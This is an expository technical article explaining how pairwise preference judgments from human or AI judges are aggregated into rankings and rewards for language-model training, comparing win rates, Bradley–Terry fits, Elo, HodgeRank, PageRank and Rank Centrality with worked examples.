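# Turning pairwise preferences into rankings that train language models

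## From pairwise judgments to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further to answer well, which requires some measure of which answers are good. Sometimes a program supplies the measure by checking the result of a maths problem or running tests on code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such verifiable rewards as the current standard. But no program can check a short story or a counsellor's reply to a patient. For tasks like these, developers rely on a judge, either a person or another language model, and often ask it which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

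Many training methods cannot use the reply as it stands. They need a number for each answer, or an order from best to worst. An aggregation rule is a procedure that produces one or the other from a set of pairwise judgments. The choice of rule matters because the judgments often conflict. (The same problem comes up in rating chess players and in counting ranked votes, and several of the rules come from there.)

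### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Judges could instead score each answer, say from 1 to 5, but people use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A 4 may therefore mean different things from different annotators. In a comparison, a harsh annotator is harsh on both answers, so the harshness doesn't affect which one they prefer. Annotators in that study agreed with one another more when comparing than when scoring.

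In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 people each. Some participants gave a number for each item, and others only said which of two items had the larger number. When the items were distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of the comparisons derived from the other group's numerical estimates. Comparing was also much quicker in that task, with a median time of 84 seconds against 305. The gap in accuracy was smaller in other tasks (40% against 46% for counting spelling mistakes), but comparing gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven. But a comparison carries only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several, so one needs many comparisons and a good way to pool them.

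*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling judgments can help. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either compared the answers or scored them against a rubric, a list of criteria with points. A single comparison favoured the intended better answer 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. When the researchers pooled the judgments on each task, the order from comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 means the same order), against 0.150 for the order from rubric scores. A comparison also took about two minutes, while a rubric score took almost five. However, the intended better answers tended to be longer, and the researchers estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length.

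The evidence is more mixed for AI judges. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about twenty different values. Its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9% of the same pairs. Direct comparison also raised agreement with the reference labels from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting a tie as half an agreement. But in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four responses per prompt and Landesberg counted the tokens used, comparison did worse than scoring.

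In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had an AI judge score 232 conference papers directly on a ten-point scale, and 97% of the scores fell between 6 and 8. Ratings built from comparisons spread the papers out more but did not order them better. The ratings' rank correlation with human reviewers was 0.410, compared with 0.422 for the direct scores.

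Comparison can also make an AI judge easier to mislead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote a judge's less preferred response to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, then asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses and 9% when it scored each separately. They also tested pairs in which both responses followed the instructions equally well, so that a tie was the right answer. Scoring produced a tie on 85–93% of these pairs, and comparison did so on 2–7%. The readiness to name a winner, which helped in Landesberg's matched pairs, leads to errors here. Similarly, in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT models picked winners between responses that they scored almost equally, and the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question.

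Pairwise comparison is well supported for human judges, and for AI judges it is a reasonable choice with a known weakness. It reveals differences that a coarse scale hides, but it also produces winners where there is no difference, so a single win from either kind of judge is weak evidence.

### The preference graph

A judge's comparisons of several responses to one prompt can be drawn as a preference graph, with a point, called a node, for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. One arrow can stand for several judgments. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model judge each pair four times and averaged the results. They placed the responses in random order because judges can favour a response because of its position.

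If every pair has an arrow, the graph is a tournament, like a sports league where every team plays every other team once, with no draws. A tournament of n responses needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 120 for sixteen.

Real graphs often have gaps. A judge may declare a tie, which in the usual construction draws no arrow. In *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), AI judges compared groups of four responses, and about 92% of the pairs received an arrow. A gap can also mean that nobody compared the pair. In Landesberg's data, only 0.02% of the prompts had all six comparisons among their four responses. The two kinds of gap look identical in the graph, but a tie is evidence that two responses are about equally good, while a missing comparison isn't evidence of anything. Some gaps are harmless, but if a judge has compared only A with B and C with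 D, no rule can place A relative to C. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through others.

Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge who compares each pair separately may violate this property, which numerical scores always satisfy. A transitive tournament fits exactly one order, in which the first response beats all the others, the second beats all but the first, and so on down to a response with no wins.

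A cycle is a chain of judgments that returns to its start, such as A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any ranking of these three responses contradicts at least one of the judgments. Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5–9% of evaluations and use transitivity as a cross-check. Judging that A beats B and B beats C supports A over C, so if the judge also prefers C to A, at least one of the three judgments is suspect. They assume that most cycles come from random error and not from a real circular preference.

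### Where an order enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with which Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt the model samples a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then gives response i the advantage

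$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the group's rewards typically lie from their mean. A positive advantage means that the response did better than its group's average, and training makes it more likely. A negative advantage means that it did worse, and training makes it less likely.

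If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the group would provide no signal about which answer to favour. The formula would also divide by zero, which implementations avoid by adding a small constant, as in *OR Else* (2026). Some versions, including the one Baldo and colleagues used, don't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, cautions that dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

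The advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. Adding 10 to every reward does not change it, and the best of four poor responses still gets a positive advantage. The formula needs a number for each response, which a comparing judge does not give, even though a relative measure seems to suit such a judge. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model and a comparing model on the same preference data. The comparing model was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of its lead disappeared when they used the probability it gave to a preference as the reward. They propose building the reward from the ranking instead. They require the reward to preserve order, so that a preferred response always gets the higher reward, though no reward can do this for every judgment in a cycle.

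In early reinforcement learning from human feedback, researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons people made across many prompts. That model then scored each new response during training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO cannot use ties, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) filters them out before training. Ranking the responses first helps to decide which pairs to train on. Without a ranking, a cycle of three responses enters the data as three pairs in which each response is preferred once and rejected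 once, so the pairs push the model in conflicting directions.

Developers can also use a ranking to select examples for the model to imitate. They sample several responses, keep the best, and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. Guo and colleagues call this rejection sampling and used it between two rounds of reinforcement learning. Only the top of the ranking matters for this method, and mistakes there can greatly lower the quality of the selected response. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the choice is random, and the expected quality of the selected response falls from 0.90 to about 0.74.

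### Four responses and one odd result

A small example shows the difficulty. A judge compares four responses, A, B, C and D, once per pair and without ties. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A.

| Response | Beats | Loses to | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D | 2 |
| B | C, D | A | 2 |
| C | D | A, B | 1 |
| D | A | B, C | 1 |

The graph is a tournament, but it isn't transitive because A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. Counting wins ties A with B and C with D. D's only win is over A.

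D's win over A is the only one of the six judgments that does not fit the order A, B, C, D, so it may be a mistake by the judge. One can also read it in D's favour, because A has as many wins as any response in the group and only D beat it. But one mistake in six judgments is to be expected from a judge as inconsistent as the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). In that study, ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

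D's win may mean that D is good or that the judge made a mistake. Aggregation rules differ in how they treat such a win, and with some training methods the choice of rule can determine whether the model becomes more or less likely to write responses like D.

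## Scores from win counts and fitted strengths

The simplest way to treat D's win over A is to count it like any other win, as the win rate does. A response's win rate is its number of wins divided by its number of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. In the four-response example, the win rates are 2/3 for A and B and 1/3 for C and D.

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) ranked search results by win counts in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. For each pair of documents, they asked a language model twice which one better matched the query, swapping their order the second time. A document earned a point if the model chose it both times, and each document earned half a point if the two answers disagreed. With an open model of 20 billion parameters, this method scored 70.7 on a standard measure of ranking quality in one test, against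 70.6 for a method in which GPT-4 sorted whole lists. In a second test, the GPT-4 method scored higher, with 75.6 against 72.4.

Two voting rules also score candidates by counting pairwise wins. The Borda count uses ranked ballots. With n candidates, the first on a ballot gets n − 1 points, the second n − 2, and the last none. A candidate therefore gets one point for each candidate ranked below it, and its total over all ballots is its number of pairwise wins. Copeland's rule decides each pair by majority, then counts the opponents each candidate beats.

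Borda and Copeland both reduce to counting wins when each pair is judged once, but they can disagree when each pair is judged several times. Suppose five judges compare X, Y and Z. X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 3 to 2, while Y beats Z by 5 to 0. Borda puts Y first, because Y has seven wins, X six and Z two. Copeland puts X first, because X has a majority over both of the others. Copeland ignores the margins, and a margin of 3 to 2 is weak evidence if judges are as inconsistent as the studies above found. But anyone who thinks a majority should settle each pair will dislike Borda. As Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, an item that beats every other by majority is guaranteed under Borda only to rank above an item that loses to every other.

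### Fitting strengths with the Bradley–Terry model

A win rate describes past comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model goes further and gives each item i a positive strength πᵢ, from which it derives the chance that i beats j:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. DPO and most reward models for language models use the same formula. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the scale is arbitrary. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which makes each strength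 the odds of beating an average item.

What goes in is wᵢⱼ, the number of times i beat j, for every pair. The fit looks for the strengths that make these results most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\pi) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Write Wᵢ for i's total number of wins and mᵢⱼ for the number of comparisons between i and j. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to πᵢ to zero and multiplying by πᵢ then gives

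$$W_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The right side is i's expected number of wins under the model, given its opponents. So at the best fit, every item's expected wins equal its actual wins.

In the four-response example, the strengths 3, 3, 1 and 1 satisfy this condition. A's expected wins are 1/2 against B and 3/4 each against C and D, which total 2. C's are 1/4 each against A and B and 1/2 against D, which total 1. These strengths give the six observed judgments a joint probability of 27/1024, compared with 16/1024 if all four responses were equally strong. A modest improvement is to be expected from six judgments, one of which contradicts the rest.

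There is usually no formula for the solution, so a program finds it by repetition. Zermelo's method starts from any positive strengths and keeps replacing each one by

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

If all four responses start at 1, the ratio of A's strength to C's is 2 after one round, 2.55 after two and 2.80 after three, and it approaches 3. Newman rearranged the same condition into a faster update:

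$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}$$

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that i beats j under the current strengths, so an item's strength grows if it won more comparisons than expected under those strengths.

On artificial data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method needed about 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's needed 12. This difference in speed hardly matters for a group of eight or sixteen responses. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) proved in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's method can fail to converge if a program updates all the strengths at once instead of one after another.

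The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. It uses a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce: the probability of choosing an item from a set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. The model produces a ranking by choosing the top item with this rule, removing it, choosing the next from those left, and so on. If A, B, C and D have strengths 3, 3, 1 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/8 × 3/5 × 1/2, or about 11%. The extension is useful when judges rank several responses at once. If they compare only pairs, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

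### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo developed his rating system in 1959, and chess and many other games use it. It takes results one at a time. Before each game the system computes i's chance of winning from the difference in ratings, and after the game it corrects both ratings by the surprise:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(y - p_{ij}), \qquad R_j \leftarrow R_j - K(y - p_{ij})$$

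Here y is 1 if i won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a draw, and K sets the step size. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The second formula takes a small step up the gradient of the log-likelihood of a single game, since the derivative of log pᵢⱼ with respect to log πᵢ is 1 − pᵢⱼ. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) therefore describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size.

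Each correction depends on the current ratings, so the final ratings depend on the order of the judgments. With every response starting at 1000 and K set to 32, the six judgments in the four-response example can produce different rankings. If D's win over A comes last, the ratings are 1012 for A, 1016 for B, 985 for C and 986 for D, which ranks them B, A, D, C. If that win comes first and the other five judgments stay in the same order, the ratings are 1017, 1016, 985 and 982, which ranks them A, B, C, D.

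*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring this uncertainty by recomputing the ratings on 1,000 random resamples of the games and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025), ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, became much smoother when the step size K shrank over time.

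Elo can follow players whose skill changes and can add new games without refitting the old ones. Responses to one prompt do not change while a judge compares them, so Elo's dependence on the order of comparisons brings no benefit, and it is better to fit all the judgments together.

### HodgeRank

Jiang and colleagues proposed fitting the differences between scores directly. Their method, now known as HodgeRank, takes the average result yᵢⱼ of each compared pair, which is the share of comparisons that i won minus the share that it lost. A single win gives +1, a single loss −1 and a tie 0. It then finds the scores whose differences come closest to these results:

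$$\min_s \sum_{\{i,j\}} m_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - y_{ij})^2$$

where mᵢⱼ is again the number of comparisons between i and j, and the sum runs over the pairs that have at least one. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives one linear equation per item:

$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j) = \text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i$$

A computer can solve these equations without repeated updates. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so people usually choose scores that sum to zero.

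The fit also leaves a residual, the part of the results that no set of scores can reproduce. Jiang and colleagues treat a small residual as a certificate that the ranking is reliable, and a large one as a sign of cycles. With plain wins and losses, the residual is informative only when compared with its value for a tournament without cycles, which is not zero. If A beats B and B beats C, additive scores would require A to beat C by twice as much, but the judge can only report another win. For a perfectly transitive tournament of four responses, the squared results add up to 6 and the residual is 1 of those 6, compared with 5 of 6 in the four-response example.

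### Why the rules agree on a complete graph

Suppose now that every pair of n items has exactly one comparison. In the HodgeRank equation for item i, the left side becomes (n − 1)sᵢ minus the sum of all the other scores. Since the scores sum to zero, the others sum to −sᵢ, and the left side is n·sᵢ. Therefore

$$s_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{n}$$

The win rate vᵢ contains the same information. An item's wins, losses and ties add up to n − 1, so wins minus losses equals (n − 1)(2vᵢ − 1), and

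$$s_i = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(2v_i - 1)$$

The two scores differ only in scale and in where they put zero. The GRPO advantage removes both differences, so training with either gives identical advantages. (If every pair has m comparisons, the first formula divides by mn instead of n, and the second is unchanged.)

When every pair of items is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the items in the same order as win counts, though with different spacing between scores. If i is stronger than j, i has a better chance than j of beating any third item, and a better than even chance of beating j, so i's expected wins are higher. At the best fit, expected wins equal actual wins, so the stronger item also has more actual wins. This still holds if each tie counts as half a win for both items. Discarding ties leaves some pairs with fewer comparisons than others, so the two orders may then differ.

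| Response | Wins–losses | Win rate | HodgeRank score | Bradley–Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–1 | 2/3 | +1/4 | 3 |
| B | 2–1 | 2/3 | +1/4 | 3 |
| C | 1–2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1 |
| D | 1–2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1 |

All three rules tie A with B and C with D, and none gives D extra credit for beating A. Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the strengths in a Bradley–Terry fit depend only on the win totals. Hamilton and colleagues list this as one of the model's defining properties. Reversing all three judgments in the cycle of A, B and D would therefore leave the strengths unchanged.

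Many other ranking rules also agree when the data are complete. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, had 20 language models attempt four sets of 30 maths problems, with 80 attempts per problem, and ranked the models by 72 methods. Depending on the problem set, the average rank correlation with the order by plain accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods reproduced that order exactly. A few voting rules and methods that weight problems by difficulty differed most, with correlations as low as 0.68. So when the judge has compared every pair in a group, win rate and a more elaborate fit often give the same order, and win rate is much easier to compute.

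### Easy opponents

Win counts and fitted strengths may no longer agree when comparisons are missing. For example, suppose a judge compares four new responses. G is strong and H is weak, and G wins nine of their ten comparisons. E is compared only with H and wins three times out of four, while F is compared only with G and wins twice out of four.

| Response | Opponents | Win rate | HodgeRank score (H = 0) | Bradley–Terry strength (H = 1) |
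|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | H | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 |
| F | G | 0.50 | 0.8 | 9 |
| G | F, H | 0.79 | 0.8 | 9 |
| H | E, G | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |

E has a much higher win rate than F, but both fitted rules put F level with G and ahead of E. This is because F won half its comparisons with G, which beats H 90% of the time, while E beat H only 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry strengths imply that F would beat E 75% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

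That prediction assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if F is even with G, and G beats H at nine to one, then F must beat H at nine to one. This is reasonable if one underlying quality decides every comparison, but it can go wrong if F does well against G for a reason that would not matter against H. The correction accounts for the opponents a response faced, but not for which of them it beat.

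*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an example from a 16-team American football league in 1998. In mid-October San Diego State and Wyoming had both won all three of their games. From the fitted model, Butler and Whelan computed the share of games each team would win if it played every other team, counting a game as half a win where the results gave no basis for comparing the two teams. Wyoming's share was 0.97 and San Diego State's was 0.60, because San Diego State had beaten only teams that had lost every game. Brigham Young had won two of three but got 0.23, because it had beaten two winless teams and lost to a team with no other win. Brigham Young finished the season with seven wins and one loss, so its raw record had been the better guide. Correcting for opponents removes a bias, but three games per team are very little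 data for estimating how good the opponents are.

### When the fit has no finite solution

Fitted strengths can grow without limit, a weakness that win rates and HodgeRank scores do not share. If A beats B in their only comparison, the likelihood is π_A/(π_A + π_B), which rises towards 1 as A's strength grows but never reaches it, so no finite strength for A fits best. The same happens to any item that wins all its comparisons, and the strength of an item that loses all of them goes to zero.

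The general condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957, is that a path of arrows from winner to loser must lead from every item to every other. Graph theorists call a graph with this property strongly connected. It is not enough for every item to have both a win and a loss. In an example by Butler and Whelan, a and b have beaten each other once, c and d have beaten each other once, and a has beaten c. All four have won and lost, but no path leads from c or d back to a or b, so the fit makes a and b infinitely stronger than c and d.

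A transitive tournament always violates Ford's condition, since its first item wins everything. More generally, any graph without cycles violates it, because no chain of wins leads back to the item it started from. This is a problem for training because the plain fit fails when the judge is perfectly consistent. More than 90% of the groups of four that Liu and colleagues examined had no cycle, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit would have had no finite solution for nearly all of those groups. A tie that counts as half a win each way can occasionally close the loop and make the solution finite. The four-response example has finite strengths only because of D's unexpected win over A.

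A program may not report the failure. Newman's update divides by zero for a response without losses, so the problem is obvious immediately. Zermelo's update keeps raising that response's strength, so the fitted strengths depend on when the program stops. Repeated passes of Elo over the same judgments have the same flaw, because an unbeaten response gains points on every pass.

The usual repair is a penalty on extreme strengths. Newman's version assumes beforehand that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Mathematically this is the same as giving every item two extra games against an imaginary opponent of strength 1, one won and one lost. Those games link every item to every other, so a finite solution always exists. Zermelo's update becomes

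$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i + 1}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j) + 2/(\pi_i + 1)}$$

For a transitive tournament of four, the strengths are about 3.4, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The penalty also affects fits that did not need it, reducing the ratio of A's strength to C's from 3 to about 2 in the four-response example.

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a small fraction ε of a win in both directions to every pair that has been compared. This works as long as the comparisons connect all the items, but the size of this penalty can strongly affect the result. If A has beaten B once, the fitted odds are (1 + ε)/ε, which is 11 to 1 for an ε of 0.1 and 101 to 1 for an ε of 0.01, and a single judgment is not enough evidence to choose between them. On a complete graph, both values leave the order unchanged, so the choice hardly matters for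 ranking, but the distances between the strengths depend partly on which ε the analyst chooses.

Those distances matter when the scores are used as rewards. In the transitive tournament of four responses, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and using them as rewards gives the second-best response an advantage of +0.45. With Newman's penalised strengths as rewards, the best response scores so far above the others that the mean is close to the second-best response's reward, and the second-best response's advantage is almost exactly zero. Using the logarithms of the strengths raises that advantage to about +0.42.

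## PageRank and other random-walk scores

Win rates, HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry model give D no extra credit for beating A. Random-walk scores do, because they rely on transitive voting: each response passes its own score on to the responses that beat it, so a win over a strong response is worth more than a win over a weak one. (The moral graph, which records which human values people judge wiser than others, ranks values in this way.)

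A random walk starts at one response, moves to a randomly chosen response that beat it, and repeats. A response's random-walk score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. A response gets many visits if it beat many others or beat one that is visited often.

Wins over stronger teams raise a team's random-walk score more, and the effect can be large. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) ranked the 16 teams that played one-day international cricket in 2012. England and Scotland both won 60% of their matches, but the random walk gave England a score of 0.153 and Scotland only 0.003. Scotland had played only 15 matches, though, and a version of the method that allows for small samples gave England 0.096 and Scotland 0.062.

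### PageRank

Sergey Brin and Larry Page introduced PageRank in 1998 to rank web pages, with each link acting as a vote for the page it leads to. For comparisons, each loser links to the responses that beat it. Write fᵢⱼ for the share of the comparisons between i and j that i won, and Lⱼ for the sum of the shares that j lost to all its opponents. With one judgment per pair, Lⱼ is simply j's number of losses. In the version that Hariri and colleagues used, the score xᵢ then satisfies

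$$x_i = \frac{1-d}{n} + d \sum_j x_j\,\frac{f_{ij}}{L_j}$$

where n is the number of responses. A loser splits its score among the responses that beat it, so a response with one loss gives everything to one winner, and a response with three losses gives each winner a third.

The damping factor d is often 0.85. The walker follows a judgment with probability d and otherwise jumps to a random response. The jumps give every response a small base score and weaken long chains of judgments, because each step multiplies the weight by d.

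A short chain of wins illustrates transitive voting. To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses a base score of 0.15 instead of 0.15/n, which only multiplies every score by n. Suppose the only judgments are that R beat P and Q, S beat R, and V beat T and U. P, Q, T and U have no wins, so each scores 0.15. R and V each score 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405. S receives R's whole score, so it scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.494. S therefore ranks above V, although V has two wins and S has one.

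This seems reasonable, since S's win over R also implies that S is better than P and Q. But the result is fragile. If one more response had beaten R, R's score would be split between that response and S, and S would fall to 0.322, below V, without any change in S's own record.

In PageRank, a response's own losses do not appear in the formula for its score. They only determine how it divides that score among the responses that beat it. If S had also lost to five responses that appeared in no other comparisons, it would still score 0.494. Losing a comparison is evidence that a response is worse, but PageRank leaves this evidence out of the response's score because it was designed for web pages, where linking to other pages is not a fault.

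### Rank Centrality

Negahban and colleagues designed Rank Centrality specifically for comparisons. It uses the same walk with a different normalisation. Let c be the largest number of opponents that any response has faced. From j, the walker moves to i or stays where it is with probabilities

$$P(j \to i) = \frac{f_{ij}}{c}, \qquad P(j \to j) = 1 - \frac{L_j}{c}$$

All responses share the same divisor c, so a response with few losses holds on to the walker for longer. In the long run, the weight that leaves a response must equal the weight that arrives, which gives

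$$x_i = \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_j x_j\, f_{ij}$$

With one judgment per pair, a response's score is therefore the sum of the scores of the responses it beat, divided by the number of times it lost. PageRank instead divides the score of each response it beat by that response's number of losses, then adds the results.

Without damping, a response's PageRank score is proportional to its Rank Centrality score multiplied by its number of losses. (Substituting xᵢ = yᵢLᵢ into the PageRank formula with d = 1 turns it into the Rank Centrality formula for y.) So undamped PageRank inflates the scores of responses that lose often, and of responses that a judge has compared often, since more comparisons bring more losses. For example, a response with six equally good opponents would score twice as high as an equally good response with three such opponents.

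In the earlier example with easy opponents, Rank Centrality gives E, F, G and H scores in the ratio 3:9:9:1, exactly matching their Bradley–Terry strengths. But PageRank with damping 0.85 gives E 0.109, F 0.314, G 0.391 and H 0.186. It ranks H above E, although E won three of their four comparisons, because E has faced only H and so passes score only to H.

An older approach does not divide at all. In 1952 the mathematician Teh-Hsing Wei proposed scoring each item in proportion to the total score of the items it beat:

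$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j$$

where wᵢⱼ is again the number of times i beat j. The scores form what mathematicians call the leading eigenvector of the table of wins, and λ is its eigenvalue. Every loser passes its full score to each response that beat it, however many there are.

### The four responses again

In the four-response example, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A program can find the Rank Centrality scores by giving each response a weight of 0.25 and then moving the weight one step at a time. Here c is 3, so at each step a response sends a third of its weight to each response that beat it and keeps the rest. After one step, A and B have 0.333 each and C and D have 0.167 each, which matches the order of the win counts. After two steps, A has 0.389, B 0.333, D 0.167 and C 0.111. D is now ahead of C because some of the weight that A gained in the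 first step has moved to D. The scores settle at 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for D and 0.1 for C.

| Response | Wins | Eigenvector score | Rank Centrality | PageRank (d = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.321 | 0.4 | 0.306 |
| B | 2 | 0.283 | 0.3 | 0.233 |
| C | 1 | 0.165 | 0.1 | 0.164 |
| D | 1 | 0.230 | 0.2 | 0.297 |

All three methods break both ties and put D above C, but only PageRank puts D above B. A's only loss was to D, so PageRank passes all of A's weight to D, less the damping, which accounts for 0.260 of D's score of 0.297. B beat C and D, but each of them lost twice, so B gets only half of the weight each passes on. In Rank Centrality, D's two losses halve what it gains from A.

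With win rates as rewards, B's GRPO advantage is +1 and D's is −1. Rank Centrality scores would give +0.45 and −0.45, while PageRank scores would give −0.29 and +0.83. Training on the PageRank scores would therefore make the model more likely to write responses like D and less likely to write responses like B, even though B has more wins and beat D directly.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the extra credit for beating A is not justified, at least when every pair has been compared equally often, because only the win totals then matter. Giving that credit requires a different account of how judges err. Some guidance comes from Altman and Tennenholtz, who showed in 2005 that PageRank is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Negahban and colleagues conclude that PageRank suits applications where those axioms make sense, and Rank Centrality suits those where the Bradley–Terry model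 does.

### The accuracy guarantee

Rank Centrality recovers Bradley–Terry strengths if there are enough comparisons. With unlimited data, the share fᵢⱼ equals πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If each response's score equals its strength, the flow from j to i is proportional to πⱼπᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), and so is the flow from i to j. The two flows cancel for every pair, so the scores no longer change. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) explains that this is the only solution as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

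Real data are limited, so Negahban and colleagues proved a bound on the error. Suppose that a judge compares each chosen pair k times and the Bradley–Terry model is true. Then, with high probability,

$$\frac{\lVert x-\pi\rVert}{\lVert \pi\rVert} \le C_0\,\frac{b^{5/2}\,\kappa}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{k\,c}}$$

The left side is the distance between the estimated and true scores, divided by the size of the true scores. Both sets are scaled to sum to 1. C₀ is a constant, b is the strongest item's strength divided by the weakest's, and κ is the largest number of opponents divided by the smallest. Halving the bound requires four times as many comparisons per pair.

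The spectral gap ξ measures how well connected the comparisons are. It depends on a second random walk, which ignores the results and moves at random between items that the judge has compared. The gap is large if the walker's position soon stops depending on where it started, and close to zero if the walker stays in one part of the graph for a long time. For 15 items, ξ is 0.93 if the judge has compared every pair, and 0.02 if the items form a ring and the judge has compared each one only with its two neighbours. The smaller gap alone makes the bound more than forty times looser. In a ring, only long chains of noisy comparisons connect distant items.

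If the judge compares randomly chosen pairs from n items, slightly more than n log n comparisons are enough for the error to approach zero as n grows. Hardly any method could succeed with fewer, because some items would then probably have no chain of comparisons connecting them to the rest.

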